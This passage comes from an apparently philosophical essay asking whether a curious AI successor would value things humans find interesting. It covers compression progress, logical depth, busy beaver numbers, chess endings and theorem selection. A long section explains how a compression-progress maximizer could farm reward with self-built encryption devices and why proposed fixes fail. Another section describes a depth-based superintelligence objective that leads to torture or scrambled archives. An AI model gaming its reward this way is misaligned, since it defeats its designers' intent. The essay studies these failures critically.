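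A successor comes close to being Grimm's immortal. It might have billions of years and many desks, so on Kvanvig and Lynch's view, little would outweigh the small but real good of counting the dust on them. Grimm's counterevidence comes from human reactions. If the successor found counting dust appealing, Grimm would need some further reason to say that it was making a mistake, and so would anyone who trusts their own indifference to dust.

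Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, argues that the objection to truth as the aim of inquiry rests on bad counting. Philosophers typically compare one truth about the distance between two grains of sand with one truth about how stars form, and conclude that because we would rather learn about the stars, inquiry must aim at something besides truth. But one sentence can contain much more truth than another. Someone who knows that a man has a daughter and a son knows more than someone who knows only about the daughter, though the word "and" isn't a reliable guide to how much truth a sentence contains. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by the number of swigs. We may prefer the truth about stars because it contains more truth.

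This would be the most helpful reply for the hopeful argument if it came with a way to measure how much truth a sentence holds, because a successor that wanted as much truth as possible would then prefer stars to sand without any help from human taste. Treanor doesn't offer a measure here, and says that the objection can't succeed without one either. The obvious candidate is bits, but enough facts about sand would add up to more bits than the facts about stars. Even if the sentence about stars holds a thousand times as much truth as a sentence about two grains, a beach has more than a thousand pairs of grains. Human inquirers rarely face this problem because they can't measure a whole beach.

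Others try to keep truth as the basic good by saying more about the inquirer. Pritchard's *In Defence of Veritism* explains the pursuit of truth through what an intellectually virtuous person would seek. Presumably she would prefer truths about the stars to truths about sand. That gives humans a standard for criticizing a successor that preferred sand, but no reason to expect the successor to have her virtues.

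Grimm's own proposal comes closest to describing what information gain leaves out. He argues that some topics are interesting in their own right, at least partly independently of who is considering them. He traces their interest to a few basic questions, chiefly what kinds of things there are, how they work and how they came to be that way. These questions all concern how things depend on one another. By this standard, a law of nature is very interesting because it describes such dependence. The number of grains in a patch of the Sahara is of no interest because the patch isn't a natural kind of thing. Grimm thinks fireflies fascinate people because we don't expect animals to light up, and an animal that doesn't fit our categories makes us wonder whether those categories are correct.

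A successor with this sort of curiosity would do something that people could recognize as science. But Grimm's account covers what deserves interest, and nothing in it forces an artificial mind to be interested in those things. Some trivial facts about sand also answer the kind of question he describes. Why a grain lies here and not a millimeter to the left, for example, depends on a long history of wind and water. Grimm himself wonders whether the history of a saucer of mud is really interesting, and does not settle the question.

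The number of redheads in Beiseker, a village in Alberta, is a standard example of a trivial fact. But Grimm points out that if it equaled the number of blondes and brunettes combined, anyone would want to know why. The headcount would then be interesting only as part of a pattern, or of a break from the usual one. Information gain about the headcount doesn't reflect this. If an agent thought two possible numbers of redheads equally likely, it would gain the same number of bits from learning either one, even if only one of them fit a pattern.

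## Compression progress and puzzles made to be solved

A headcount becomes interesting when it fits a pattern, and Schmidhuber's measure, compression progress, increases when an agent finds a pattern that lets it store its data in fewer bits. Suppose an agent has records on a thousand villages the size of Beiseker and uses 10 bits to store each village's number of redheads. It notices that in every village the redheads equal the blondes and brunettes combined. It can delete the redhead counts, write the rule once in perhaps 50 bits, and still recover every number, saving almost 10,000 bits. In a single village the same coincidence would save nothing, because the rule takes more bits than the number it replaces.

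Schmidhuber's agent stores everything it has sensed and done. He thinks this is realistic even for people. By his estimate, half of the brain's capacity could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits a second, comparable to a film at reasonable resolution. The agent also runs a compressor, a program that keeps looking for shorter ways to store the same record. The length of the compressed record has to include the compressor's rules as well as the details those rules don't capture. Otherwise the agent could make the record seem shorter just by moving data into the rules.

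An observation is *beautiful* to an observer, in Schmidhuber's sense, if the observer's compressor can store it in few bits. He uses this to explain why mathematicians admire short proofs and, more speculatively, why many people prefer faces like their own, which they see in the mirror every day. But a beautiful thing can be boring. It is *interesting* only while the number of bits needed to store it is falling, and the faster the fall, the more interesting it is. In mathematical terms, interest is the first derivative of beauty. The agent's reward is the number of bits saved:

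reward = (length of the record with the old compressor) − (length of the same record with the new one)

Both lengths refer to the same record, so the agent earns nothing just by collecting data that are easy to store.

### What earns the reward

Static gives the agent no reward, because each frame takes 1,000 bits to encode however long it watches. A dark room also gives it no reward after the first few moments, since one line of code describes everything it sees. According to The New Atlantis (2009), which covered one of Schmidhuber's talks live, he used the dark room as his example of boredom and contrasted it with music, which has more bits to begin with and so leaves more to discover. He doesn't think all music is interesting, since nobody wants a song they have just heard ten times in a row, or one whose rhythm and harmony are completely strange. The best next song is unfamiliar, but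 close enough to what the listener knows for her to pick up its pattern quickly.

The agent gets a large reward for discovering a new law of physics. Suppose it has records of 1,000 falling apples, each with 1,000 heights that fill 10,000 bits, for a total of 10 million bits. It then discovers the law of gravity, which takes 500 bits to write down and leaves 2,000 bits of starting heights and measurement errors for each apple. The record shrinks to about 2 million bits, so the reward is about 8 million bits. When the next apple falls, the agent stores the fall in 2,000 bits and gets no reward, because it already has the law.

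Under information gain, the law of gravity earned no more reward than the weight of one grain of sand. Compression progress rewards the law far more. Knowing one grain's weight doesn't help the agent store the other weights more compactly, except by showing how much grains typically vary, which it learns once. The agent also can't compress the order of a shuffled deck. It is rewarded for the digits of pi only once, when it finds a program that generates them.

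This makes compression progress the strongest formal candidate for step 2 of the hopeful argument. The agent has no reason to stay with noise or with a pattern it has mastered, so it has to keep moving to patterns it doesn't yet know. Schmidhuber's evidence that people work this way is mostly anecdotal. When he learned to juggle three balls as an adult, he noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he improved, and his small daughter later grinned when she first stood up. He also proposed experiments to test whether people enjoy themselves most when their predictions are improving fastest.

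Even when nobody is trying to exploit the measure, the number of bits a discovery saves can differ a lot from how important people find it. Suppose an agent watches a room through a camera for a year, recording nearly 800 million frames, and discovers that the lamp flickers in a fixed rhythm. If knowing the rhythm saves 1 bit a frame, the discovery saves almost 800 million bits. Newton's laws already predict the planets so well that general relativity might save an astronomer a few bits on each sighting of Mercury and almost nothing on most other planets. A million sightings of Mercury would save a few million bits. Savings depend on how much of the agent's own record a pattern covers, and the lamp's rhythm covers every frame. A successor with instruments across the galaxy would have a record in which relativity mattered more, but that record would also contain many patterns as trivial as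 the lamp's.

The New Atlantis raised another doubt, using Jackson Pollock's painting *Autumn Rhythm*. Viewers are moved by the painting itself and not by the short equations that might generate something like it, even though fractals in the painting may help explain why people like it. Schmidhuber has a partial answer. He drew a butterfly from simple geometric rules, and he reports that people who understand the rules tend to appreciate the drawing more. He also accepts that such a picture becomes boring once the viewer has learned its pattern, even if she still finds it beautiful. But people go back to pictures they know by heart, which an agent that wanted only compression progress wouldn't do.

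Schmidhuber put the regularities into those drawings after hundreds of failed attempts, and viewers enjoyed finding them. A curious successor could also make patterns for itself to find, and it might put much less effort into them.

### A million encrypted zeros

Yudkowsky raised this objection in the question period after Schmidhuber's talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. By his account, Schmidhuber had proposed gains in compression as the only goal an AI would need, arguing that this goal would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky agreed that doing science earns the reward, but said an AI would earn the most by building something that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s with a secret key and then reveals the key.

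A cipher scrambles data using a key. Suppose a device encrypts a million zeros with a key of 256 random bits and shows the agent the encrypted stream. Without the key, the agent finds no pattern and has to store all million bits. Then the device shows it the key. The agent can now replace the stream with an instruction to encrypt a million zeros with this key, which takes 256 bits for the key and about 20 for the number of zeros. It also needs the cipher's program, but it only has to store that once. It has saved about 999,700 bits. The device then repeats the process with another key.

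Eight rounds yield as much reward as the discovery of gravity did from a thousand falling apples. An ordinary laptop can encrypt a million bits in a fraction of a millisecond, so it could run thousands of rounds a second and supply billions of bits of reward. Neither physics nor music can supply as much. A successor that maximized compression progress would have reason to cover the galaxy with these devices, and a human visitor would see static, then a short string of digits, then more static. That is hardly more varied than the galaxy of a successor that seeks surprise, even though Schmidhuber designed his measure to avoid static.

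### Attempts to rule it out

One defense is that the agent hasn't discovered anything, because the short program containing the key existed before the agent knew it. Revealing the key indeed doesn't change the ideal description length. An agent with unlimited computing time could have found the key by trying every one. Any physical agent would fail, since there are about 10⁷⁷ keys, and testing a trillion trillion of them a second would take more than 10⁴⁵ years. So revealing the key improves compression only for an agent with limited computing time.

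But the records of falling apples also had a short description before anyone thought of gravity. Schmidhuber has to define interest for a "computationally limited" observer, because an unlimited one would already have found every pattern in its data. If compression gains that exist only for limited agents don't count, then the gains from discovering physical laws don't count either.

The trick still works when the agent sees it coming, because the device draws the key from a random source and hides it until the stream is over. If the agent had chosen the key itself and kept a record of it, it would already have the short description when the stream arrived, and there would be nothing to save. With a random, hidden key, the agent may know that the stream is a million encrypted zeros and that the key will follow in a moment, but it can't shorten the stream until then. This foresight makes the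 device more attractive, because Schmidhuber's agent is supposed to look for things that it can't compress yet but expects to be able to compress later.

A designer could change the rule so that the agent is rewarded for the difference between its actual and expected savings. The devices would then be worthless to the agent, but so would everything else it could plan to do. If its expectations are accurate on average, the difference will average zero whether it studies physics or static, so it would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

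Penalizing computation time looks more promising, but a standard way of doing so barely penalizes decryption. Schmidhuber (2007) wanted the program that describes the data to be "short and hopefully fast", and the appendix to his longer paper has a section on measures that take time into account. One such measure, due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Decryption is fast. If it takes 4 million steps, the measure adds 22 bits, against 20 for printing the million stored bits in a million steps, so the agent still saves about 999,700 bits. Finding the key takes impossibly long, but Levin's measure counts only the time needed to run a program, not the time needed to find that program.

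A designer could instead subtract a fixed number of bits from the reward for every computing step, but a penalty large enough to remove the incentive to solve these puzzles would first remove the incentive to do most of physics. A good cipher takes only a few steps to unscramble each bit, while forecasting the weather or calculating the mass of a proton from known laws takes vastly more computation for each bit explained.

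Another idea is to credit the agent only with patterns that it works out for itself. People do feel differently about solving a crossword and copying the answers, though the filled grid is the same. This rule would stop the device from handing over the key, but the agent could ask for an easier puzzle. A 10-bit key has only 1,024 possibilities, which a computer can try almost instantly. The agent would then have solved the puzzle itself and saved slightly more than before. An agent maximizing reward per unit of time would therefore choose the easiest puzzles that still qualified.

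The most natural repair, and I think the best, would be to give no credit for patterns that someone planted. A physicist's experiment also produces unusual data so that somebody can find a pattern in them, but nobody put the pattern there. An agent under this rule would have to study nature, and step 2 would look much safer. The drawback is that murder mysteries, fugues and Schmidhuber's butterfly all contain planted patterns, so the rule would keep the science in his theory and lose most of the art. Like a list of approved questions, the rule would also have to come from a designer, here one who thought encrypted zeros were pointless.

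One of Schmidhuber's early designs, from 1997, might have resisted the trick in another way. It had two competing modules. Each could propose a small program and bet on its result, and the other could either accept the bet by predicting a different result or refuse it. When they ran the program, the loser gave reward to the winner. A module that had hidden a key could win a few bets about the encrypted stream, but its opponent would presumably learn to refuse them. To keep winning, the module would need to find things its opponent was wrong about. This tests discovery better than counting saved bits does, but two machines can disagree about the output of an arbitrary program as easily as about anything a human would care to know.

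Schmidhuber doesn't seem to have answered Yudkowsky's objection in print, but his papers suggest one possible answer, that he wanted curiosity mainly as a means. He argued for building it into agents that have other goals and rarely get rewards for them, because an agent that understands its past better can predict its future better. Such an agent would have a reason to leave the encryption devices alone, since they teach it nothing it can use. This is a reasonable defense of the engineering proposal, but it doesn't help the hopeful argument, which needs a successor that seeks novelty for its own sake.

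He may also think that the problem would solve itself. In a later interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he said that people will give AIs many different goals and that physics and the available resources will determine which of them dominate. On which values are good, he said that "the survivors will define this in hindsight". An AI that devoted all its resources to encrypted zeros would probably lose to one that built defenses. But an AI could build defenses first and turn to the puzzles once it had no rivals left. And if survival is what makes values good, any successor's interests would be good by definition, including an interest in encrypted zeros, which few people would find consoling.

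### Interest as expected future progress

In 2026 Schmidhuber and his colleague Vincent Herrmann revised the definition, starting with a comparison of the existing measures. If its world is small enough, an agent that seeks whatever it has seen least often ends up seeing everything equally often and learning nothing more. Information gain, learning progress and compression progress are closely related because each tracks a change in what the agent knows, but none includes the others. For example, information gain usually ignores the length of the agent's model, and learning progress depends on which skill the designer chose to score.

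In *Position*, a set of slides for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Schmidhuber and Herrmann define interestingness as "the expected future compression progress under further engagement". Their main complaint is that the last three measures can be applied to something only after the agent has learned from it, but a system that sets its own tasks has to choose them beforehand. They point out that in everyday speech, people call something interesting when they feel that it still holds secrets. The village with the suspicious number of redheads is a good example, because the coincidence hasn't saved any bits yet.

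They study mathematically whether an agent can form such expectations. They add the new object to the agent's compressed record and treat the two as one string of bits. Then they ask how short a description of that string can be as the agent uses more computation. Plotted against computation, the length starts high and drops whenever more computation makes a shorter description possible. The agent has seen the curve up to some point and tries to predict whether it will drop again.

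Their answer depends mostly on how long ago the last drop was. If the agent has looked as far as *t* and the last drop came at *m*, the chance of any further drop is roughly

2^−(*t* − *m*)

apart from a correction that depends on the length of the string. They call *t* − *m* the stagnation length. Both numbers are in bits of model complexity, so 10 more bits without a drop make another drop about a thousand times less likely. The size of the earlier drops and how many there were hardly matter. This conflicts with common practice, since many systems that choose their own training tasks look mainly at how large the latest improvement was.

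How much progress to expect also depends on the *prior*, the probabilities the agent assigns to strings before looking at them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three, which they describe in terms of a monkey at a keyboard. Under the length prior, the monkey types the string itself. Under the algorithmic prior, it types a program that prints the string, so strings with short programs are more likely. The speed prior works like the algorithmic prior but also penalizes long-running programs.

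Suppose the best description so far is 1,000 bits long and the agent has searched lengths up to 200 bits. If the description length is going to drop again, the expected saving is about 2 bits under the length prior and about 400 bits under the algorithmic prior, which predicts a final length of about 600. The algorithmic prior also makes another drop about 800 times as likely, so the expected progress is about 160,000 times as large. Under the speed prior, the chance of another drop is approximately zero, because if the string had a faster short program, the agent would probably have found it already.

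They checked the pattern by running every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. This came to about 120 million programs in one system, 34 million in another and 2.3 billion in the third. In all three, recent progress went together with more future progress, and the remaining progress shrank as the wait grew longer. The speed prior's predictions were less pessimistic than in the theory, especially in one system where no program finishes very quickly.

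Herrmann and Schmidhuber admit that their theorems convert bits into running times by a function that grows faster than any function a program can compute, so most of those times are physically impossible. The curve also doesn't reflect what the object is about, although they argue that an experienced agent could bring in such knowledge through its choice of prior. They suspect that in structured subjects the whole history of progress matters, not just the latest drop. They think weather and living things keep revealing new regularities at every level, but they can't yet say formally which priors would favor such things.

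They don't discuss encrypted puzzles, and whether their account answers Yudkowsky's objection depends on how literally one takes the curve. Formally, the curve drops as soon as a short program exists that could run in the time allowed, even if the agent has no way of finding it. A short, fast program for the encrypted zeros always exists, so the curve drops almost at once and the agent earns nothing when the key is revealed later.

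This works only because the theory leaves out how hard it is to find the program. To apply their results to real machines, Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-calibrated system will stay close to the ideal curve. *Position* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), an earlier version of the argument, calls the ideal measures the limit that an agent's own models strive toward. Encrypted data badly violate this assumption, because the ideal description is only a few hundred bits plus the cipher, while the agent's description stays at a million bits.

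A real agent would have to go by its own progress, and the new definition then makes the devices look better. An agent that had built the device would know that a key was coming, so it would expect nearly a million bits of future progress from every stream. Only an agent that came across an encrypted stream in the wild would see no progress and, under their rule, give up. Even a builder that ignored what it knew and went back to whatever had yielded progress most recently would keep returning to the device, because the device would have yielded some a fraction of a millisecond earlier.

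The key counts as interesting under another of their distinctions, though that distinction seems at first to exclude it. A new object can be random, contain a pattern of its own, or reveal a shorter way to describe what the agent already knows. They call the third kind interesting in context, as a law of physics is to someone who has old measurements it explains. The key is of this kind because its 256 bits shorten a million bits that the agent had already stored.

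Human judgment would exclude the key. Herrmann and Schmidhuber discuss OMNI, a method that asks a language model trained on human writing which tasks are worth learning next. Such a model would presumably reject the ten-thousandth stream of encrypted zeros. They grant that the method works in practice but doubt that it will keep working, because people and machines learn differently and start from different knowledge, so what teaches a human something may not teach a machine anything. They allow that all general intelligences might eventually agree about what is interesting. If they are right that machines and people don't agree yet, even a compression-seeker that never built a puzzle could spend its time on patterns that have nothing to teach a human.

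## Logical depth, busy beavers and chess endings

Surprise, information gain and compression progress are all measured in bits, and each can be highest for something dull. *Logical depth* instead measures the computation needed to produce an object from its shortest description, or from one nearly as short. The physicist Charles Bennett introduced the idea in the 1980s and explains his reasons in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (Bennett, 2012). If an object's shortest program is the most plausible explanation of how the object arose, then the program's running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. A deep object therefore contains evidence that many steps went into producing it.

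A blank page scanned as a million black or white dots has a very short description, and a page of static has a very long one. In both cases the shortest program only has to print the dots, which takes about a million steps, so both pages are logically shallow. A million encrypted zeros are also shallow, because a program that contains the key can produce them quickly. Encrypting simple data, which defeats compression progress, therefore does not make the data deep.

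A program could print a bacterium's DNA letter by letter, but then every regularity in the DNA would be a coincidence, including all the genes it shares with other species. A much shorter program would have to produce those regularities by running through something like the history of life, which takes a very long time. Bennett thinks a single DNA molecule contains enough evidence of that history to be deep.

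Formally, he defines an object as *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps could be shortened by at least *s* bits. Each of those bits is an unexplained coincidence that halves the plausibility of the quick explanation. With 100 bits of significance, a short history would require a coincidence with odds of about 1 in 10³⁰.

Several properties of depth seem to support the hopeful argument. Copying adds almost nothing to depth. In Bennett's example, adding one bacterium to a flask of sterile nutrient makes its contents enormously deeper, but the billions that grow from it barely change the depth again. By the same reasoning, a galaxy of paperclips is hardly deeper than one paperclip, and mixing in random noise doesn't make it deeper. Bennett also proved the slow growth law, under which a fast process has only a low probability of turning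 shallow things into deep ones. A successor that wanted depth would have to let something long and complicated happen. Delahaye and Vidal, in *Universal ethics*, even base an ethics on this measure, with three imperatives: to preserve, augment and recursively promote organized complexity.

But something can be logically deep and still boring. One example is a string of 1,000 digits from the middle of the record 314 trillion digits of pi. Listing the digits takes about 3,300 bits. A program that computes pi and starts printing at the right place might take only 1,000 bits, but it would run for weeks on a fast server before reaching them. Unless somebody finds a much faster way to compute distant digits, the string is deep, with over 2,000 bits of significance. A successor that wanted more depth could compute pi further and keep 1,000 digits from the end, but they would be just as boring to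 read.

Depth measures how much work it takes to make a thing, which isn't the same as its value. *Measuring Complexity*, an essay on definitions like this one, concedes that work and value sometimes go together, but compares inferring value from work to Marx's labor theory of value, which traced the value of goods to the labor they required. The essay adds that people prefer the simpler of two tools that do the same job. Bennett offers depth as a measure of organized complexity and doesn't claim that deeper things are better.

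### Making human history the starting point

One way to keep depth and drop the pages of pi is to ask for depth that comes from humanity. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, tried this. Its author wanted a goal for an all-powerful machine that would prevent the end of human history without anyone having to write down what humans value. After commenters found problems with the formula, the author revised it in *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*:

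g(*u*) = D(*u*) − D(*u*/*h*)

*u* is the state of the universe at some future time, *h* is the fullest possible record of humanity today, and D(*u*) is the depth of *u*. D(*u*/*h*) is the depth of *u* for a computer that already has *h*. The machine scores well if *u* would take very long to compute from scratch but much less time starting from *h*.

The author defends this by comparing two futures of equal depth. In one, human life carries on for a few thousand years. In the other, the machine has overwritten everything with gray goo, and knowing about humans doesn't help compute the goo. The formula scores the human future higher. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving even one human value out of a superintelligence's goals could lead to something worse than extinction, and that morality can't be compressed into a simple formula. The author replies that *h* already contains the values, because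 it contains everything about people that might matter, including their brains and culture. The author says the formula was only meant to keep humanity in existence and to be roughly all right beyond that.

One commenter asked whether the formula could tell a future in which he stubs his toe from one in which he doesn't. The author answered that humanity survives stubbed toes all the time. The commenter thought that a goal that couldn't settle such an easy comparison was unlikely to settle harder ones. He also suggested a much worse case, in which people produce the most depth when pain makes them think frantically, so the machine breeds and tortures them. Another commenter pointed out that human brains compute very inefficiently, so the shortest path from *h* to a deep future would probably bypass them.

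The most damaging reply came from a commenter who said the machine would take *h*, run it through a scrambling function over and over, and fill the universe with the result. Password software does something like this to make guessing slow. The author objected that it matters whether the scrambled result counts as random. The objection is fair for short results, which are easy to print without any history behind them. But the machine could make the output longer than the shortest description of *h*, and then the shortest explanation of the output would have to go through all of human history first.

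A simpler problem is that the formula limits how high any future can score. One way to compute any future is to compute *h* first and continue from there, so D(*u*) can't be much more than D(*h*) + D(*u*/*h*), and the score can't be much more than D(*h*), the depth that humanity has already reached. A universe that contains only a perfect copy of *h* already scores D(*h*), because someone who has *h* needs no further work to produce it. An archive on a lifeless planet therefore scores as well as ten thousand more years of civilization, and so does the scrambled version. The formula distinguishes futures that depend on humanity from futures that don't, but it doesn't give a higher score to futures in which interesting things happen to people.

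### Busy beavers

Perhaps a page of pi is deep but tedious because it repeats one idea, and a subject that kept demanding new ideas would be better. The best candidate is the study of busy beaver numbers, which comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that moves along an endless strip of 0s and 1s, following a small table of rules. The rules are grouped into states, and the number of states measures how complicated the machine is. Some machines eventually stop and others run forever. The *busy beaver number* for *n* states, S(*n*), is the largest number of steps an *n*-state machine can take before stopping when it starts on a strip of 0s.

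No program can compute S(*n*) for every *n*. If one could, we could use it to determine whether any given machine ever stops, by running the machine for S(*n*) steps and checking whether it was still going. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every machine.

Yudkowsky used this in *Complex Novelty* (2008), part of a series on what would make a very long life worth living. He was reacting to a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has rewired himself to be fascinated by carving table legs and has made 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky wanted to show that better kinds of novelty exist. He suggested that because the busy beaver numbers outgrow anything a fixed rule can produce, they point to something like an endless sequence of insights that can't be reduced to earlier ones or to any summary, though he called this suggestive but not conclusive. He also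 acknowledged that a person might not find it an endless adventure to study the odd behavior of slightly larger Turing machines until the end of time. He answered that he had dealt with only one dimension of fun, the supply of novelty. Several readers pressed the complaint anyway. One couldn't see why the *n*-th irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than the *n*-th table leg, and another compared an eternity of theorems to the punishment of Sisyphus.

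When Yudkowsky wrote, mathematicians had proved only the first four busy beaver numbers, which are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since presented a proof, checked in full by computer, that the fifth, S(5), is 47,176,870. The proof covers 181,385,789 machines. Programs called deciders, each built to recognize one family of behavior, determined whether all but 13 of them halt, and those 13 needed individual proofs.

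The 13 machines are wonderful, at least to people who like this kind of thing. One falls into a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps of chaos. Another counts in a number system based on the Fibonacci numbers, and a third contains a version of the Gray code, a way of counting in which only one digit changes at a time. Blanchard and colleagues compare them to deep-sea life that people could find only by exploring. Hundreds of people joined the project for fun, most of them without any academic post. So some humans do care about busy beavers, which counts somewhat in favor of step 3 of the hopeful argument.

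It doesn't count for much, though, because nearly all of those 181 million machines interested nobody except as items to cross off. For six states there are about 33 billion machines, and when Blanchard and colleagues wrote, some 2,000 had needed individual proofs, which is again roughly one in every 15 million. The exact rate depends on how good the deciders are, but it suggests Yudkowsky was right that the supply of strange machines grows along with the total. People have enjoyed a few dozen of them, but it is much less clear whether they would enjoy the next few billion.

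The numbers also soon become too large for people to grasp. In 2008 the best lower limit on S(6) had 2,880 digits. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that a limit proved in 2022 was already too large to write out with one digit on every atom in the cosmos, and quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called it "way beyond anything that we could ever grasp". Two new records followed in June 2025. The current one, according to the bbchallenge project's page *BB(6)*, is a tower of tens (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on) whose height is a second tower of tens, whose height is a third tower about eight tens high. As of October 30, 2026, the page still listed 608 six-state machines that nobody had settled, counting equivalent ones once.

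Antihydra, one of the unsettled machines, is interesting because it resembles things people already cared about. It generates a sequence that starts at 8. An even number is multiplied by 3/2, and an odd number is multiplied by 3, reduced by 1 and halved, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. Antihydra stops only if the sequence at some point contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. The chance of that looks like about 1 in 10 to the power of 224 million, but nobody can prove that it never happens. A schoolchild can understand the question, and mathematicians recognize it as a relative of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem of the same type, whereas most machines have no such relatives.

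### Chess endings with seven pieces

Chess is a cleaner test, since people already love the game and agree on what counts as success. Computers have worked out the correct result of every position with seven pieces or fewer, counting the two kings. A program works backward by listing all the positions, marking the checkmates, then repeatedly marking every position from which a player can force a marked one, until nothing changes. Researchers at Moscow State University finished the seven-piece tables in 2012, and a more compact set, covering more than 400 trillion positions, followed in 2018.

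The longest forced win in the tables takes 549 moves, in an ending with queen and pawn against rook, bishop and knight. It couldn't normally happen in a tournament, because a player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Every move in it is known to be best, though.

Tim Krabbé, a Dutch novelist and strong chess player, wrote about an earlier computer win of more than 200 moves that a grandmaster would handle such an ending no better than someone who had learned the rules the day before. The pieces circle for hundreds of moves with no progress that a human can see. Each move is right because of what happens much later, and there seems to be no plan to describe. With about 30 legal moves a side, the winning line takes some 5,500 bits to write down, less than a few pages of prose. But memorizing it wouldn't be enough, because the defender can leave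 it at any turn, and then the attacker needs a different line. The attacker wins by following the table, which is far too big for a person to remember.

The tables are deep in Bennett's sense, because a short program containing the rules of chess can generate them, but only after a huge amount of computation, with no known quicker way. The 549-move line on its own may not be deep, because writing it out could take about as few bits as writing out the rules. For someone who already knows the rules, however, it is very deep, since the only known way to find it is to build the table.

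Grandmasters have learned from shorter endings. Queen against rook, with no other pieces, was considered a routine win. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win it against a table built by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, which always played the move that delayed defeat longest. He failed to win within fifty moves. After about two weeks of study he tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move, from a position where perfect play would have taken 31. Books had also long treated a certain setup of a knight against two bishops as a safe draw. The tables showed that the bishops win, though it can take 66 moves. In the 1990s the English grandmaster John Nunn wrote several books on endings, searching the tables for key positions and typical maneuvers that players could use.

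Browne could improve because a few ideas, such as forcing the king to the edge and then separating it from the rook, work from most starting positions in a queen-against-rook ending. Nobody has found such ideas in the 549-move win. Perhaps they exist and a machine could explain them. The win may instead be a long list of exceptions, with no explanation much shorter than the table, and then being more intelligent wouldn't make it more interesting.

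### Machine ideas that people took up

In other cases people did learn what a machine had found. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside it for ideas that human players lacked. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines it chose from the worse ones it rejected, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero got better at new positions after training on examples of it. It also had to be new, meaning that it fitted AlphaZero's own games better than a collection of human ones. The teaching test eliminated most of the candidates.

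Four top grandmasters took part in the next stage. They tried to solve puzzles built on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often the second time, though the sample is tiny and practice may account for some of the improvement. The concepts had also been filtered to keep those a student could learn, so the study shows that some machine discoveries can pass to humans but doesn't establish what share could. Judging by that filter, the share is probably small.

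Go provides evidence on a larger scale. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and within two years strong programs were available to anybody. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to judge each move against the alternatives, evaluating 58 billion hypothetical positions. The quality of human play improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also played moves that were new for the situation more often than in earlier decades, and those moves were more likely to be good. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude every other cause, such as better training in general, but the timing is consistent with the programs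 having helped.

One idea that spread was the early invasion of a corner at the point three lines from each edge. Teachers used to warn against it because it gives the opponent a strong wall facing the center, but the programs played it constantly and professionals soon did too. The idea can be stated in a sentence and comes up in nearly every game. A player who adopts it has to rethink what such a wall is worth, which changes how she judges many other positions.

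These ideas seem to have caught on because each one does so much for the person who learns it. A corner invasion or an AlphaZero concept is easy to remember and improves decisions in thousands of positions the learner has never seen, while the 549-move line is very hard to remember and helps with only one. A shared goal doesn't explain the difference, because the player with the queen in the 549-move ending is also trying to win at chess. In a similar sense, Bennett calls an object *wise* if it is deep and makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects shallow for anyone who has it. His examples are extreme, such as a complete list of which programs ever stop. Blanchard and colleagues show how useful such a list would be with an existing 25-state machine that stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture, which dates from 1742, says that every even number above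 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone who knew whether the machine stops would know whether the conjecture is true.

Bennett's definition still relies on the word "interesting" to specify which family counts, so it can't replace human judgment. It does describe a property that people look for, as when mathematicians prize theorems that help to prove many others. Humans would find more to value in a successor that sought wise objects than in one that sought deep ones. But how much an idea must be compressed to be useful depends on the size of the mind that holds it. Humans need corner invasions because they can't memorize the tables. A mind that could memorize them would have less reason to look for ideas that a person could learn, and might be content with the tables.

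## Which theorems mathematicians care about

People agree that a 549-move chess win is a win, whatever they think of the moves. Mathematics has no equivalent of winning, so mathematicians must decide which statements deserve a proof, and a curious successor would have to decide too. Mathematics may still be the best case for the hopeful argument, because a theorem that is true for a machine is also true for a person. But a machine could produce true statements forever, and their truth alone wouldn't make anyone care about them.

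### Listing every theorem

A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. Given unlimited time, a machine can therefore find every provable statement by brute force. It writes out every string of symbols, shortest first, checks whether each one is a valid proof, and records the last line of those that are. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first theorem-proving programs, described a procedure of this kind in 1957 and called it the British Museum algorithm, after the joke that monkeys with typewriters would eventually produce every book in the museum. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, remarks that the algorithm yields almost nothing anyone would call mathematics.

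One reason is that any sentence can be padded into a theorem. Adding "1 = 1 or" to the front of "17 is an even number", for example, produces a theorem, because the first part is true. The machine's list therefore contains at least one worthless theorem for every sentence its language can express, including the false ones.

The multiplication table up to 1,000 contains a million more true statements. Its answers take about 20 million bits to store, but one line of code generates them all, and someone who knows how to multiply learns nothing worth knowing by reading them. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that runs out of deep insights, then shallow ones, until its only remaining thrill is learning that 845 times 109 is 92,105. As with the digits of pi, a real agent would gain information from every product, but it would be rewarded for compression progress only once, when it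 discovered how to multiply.

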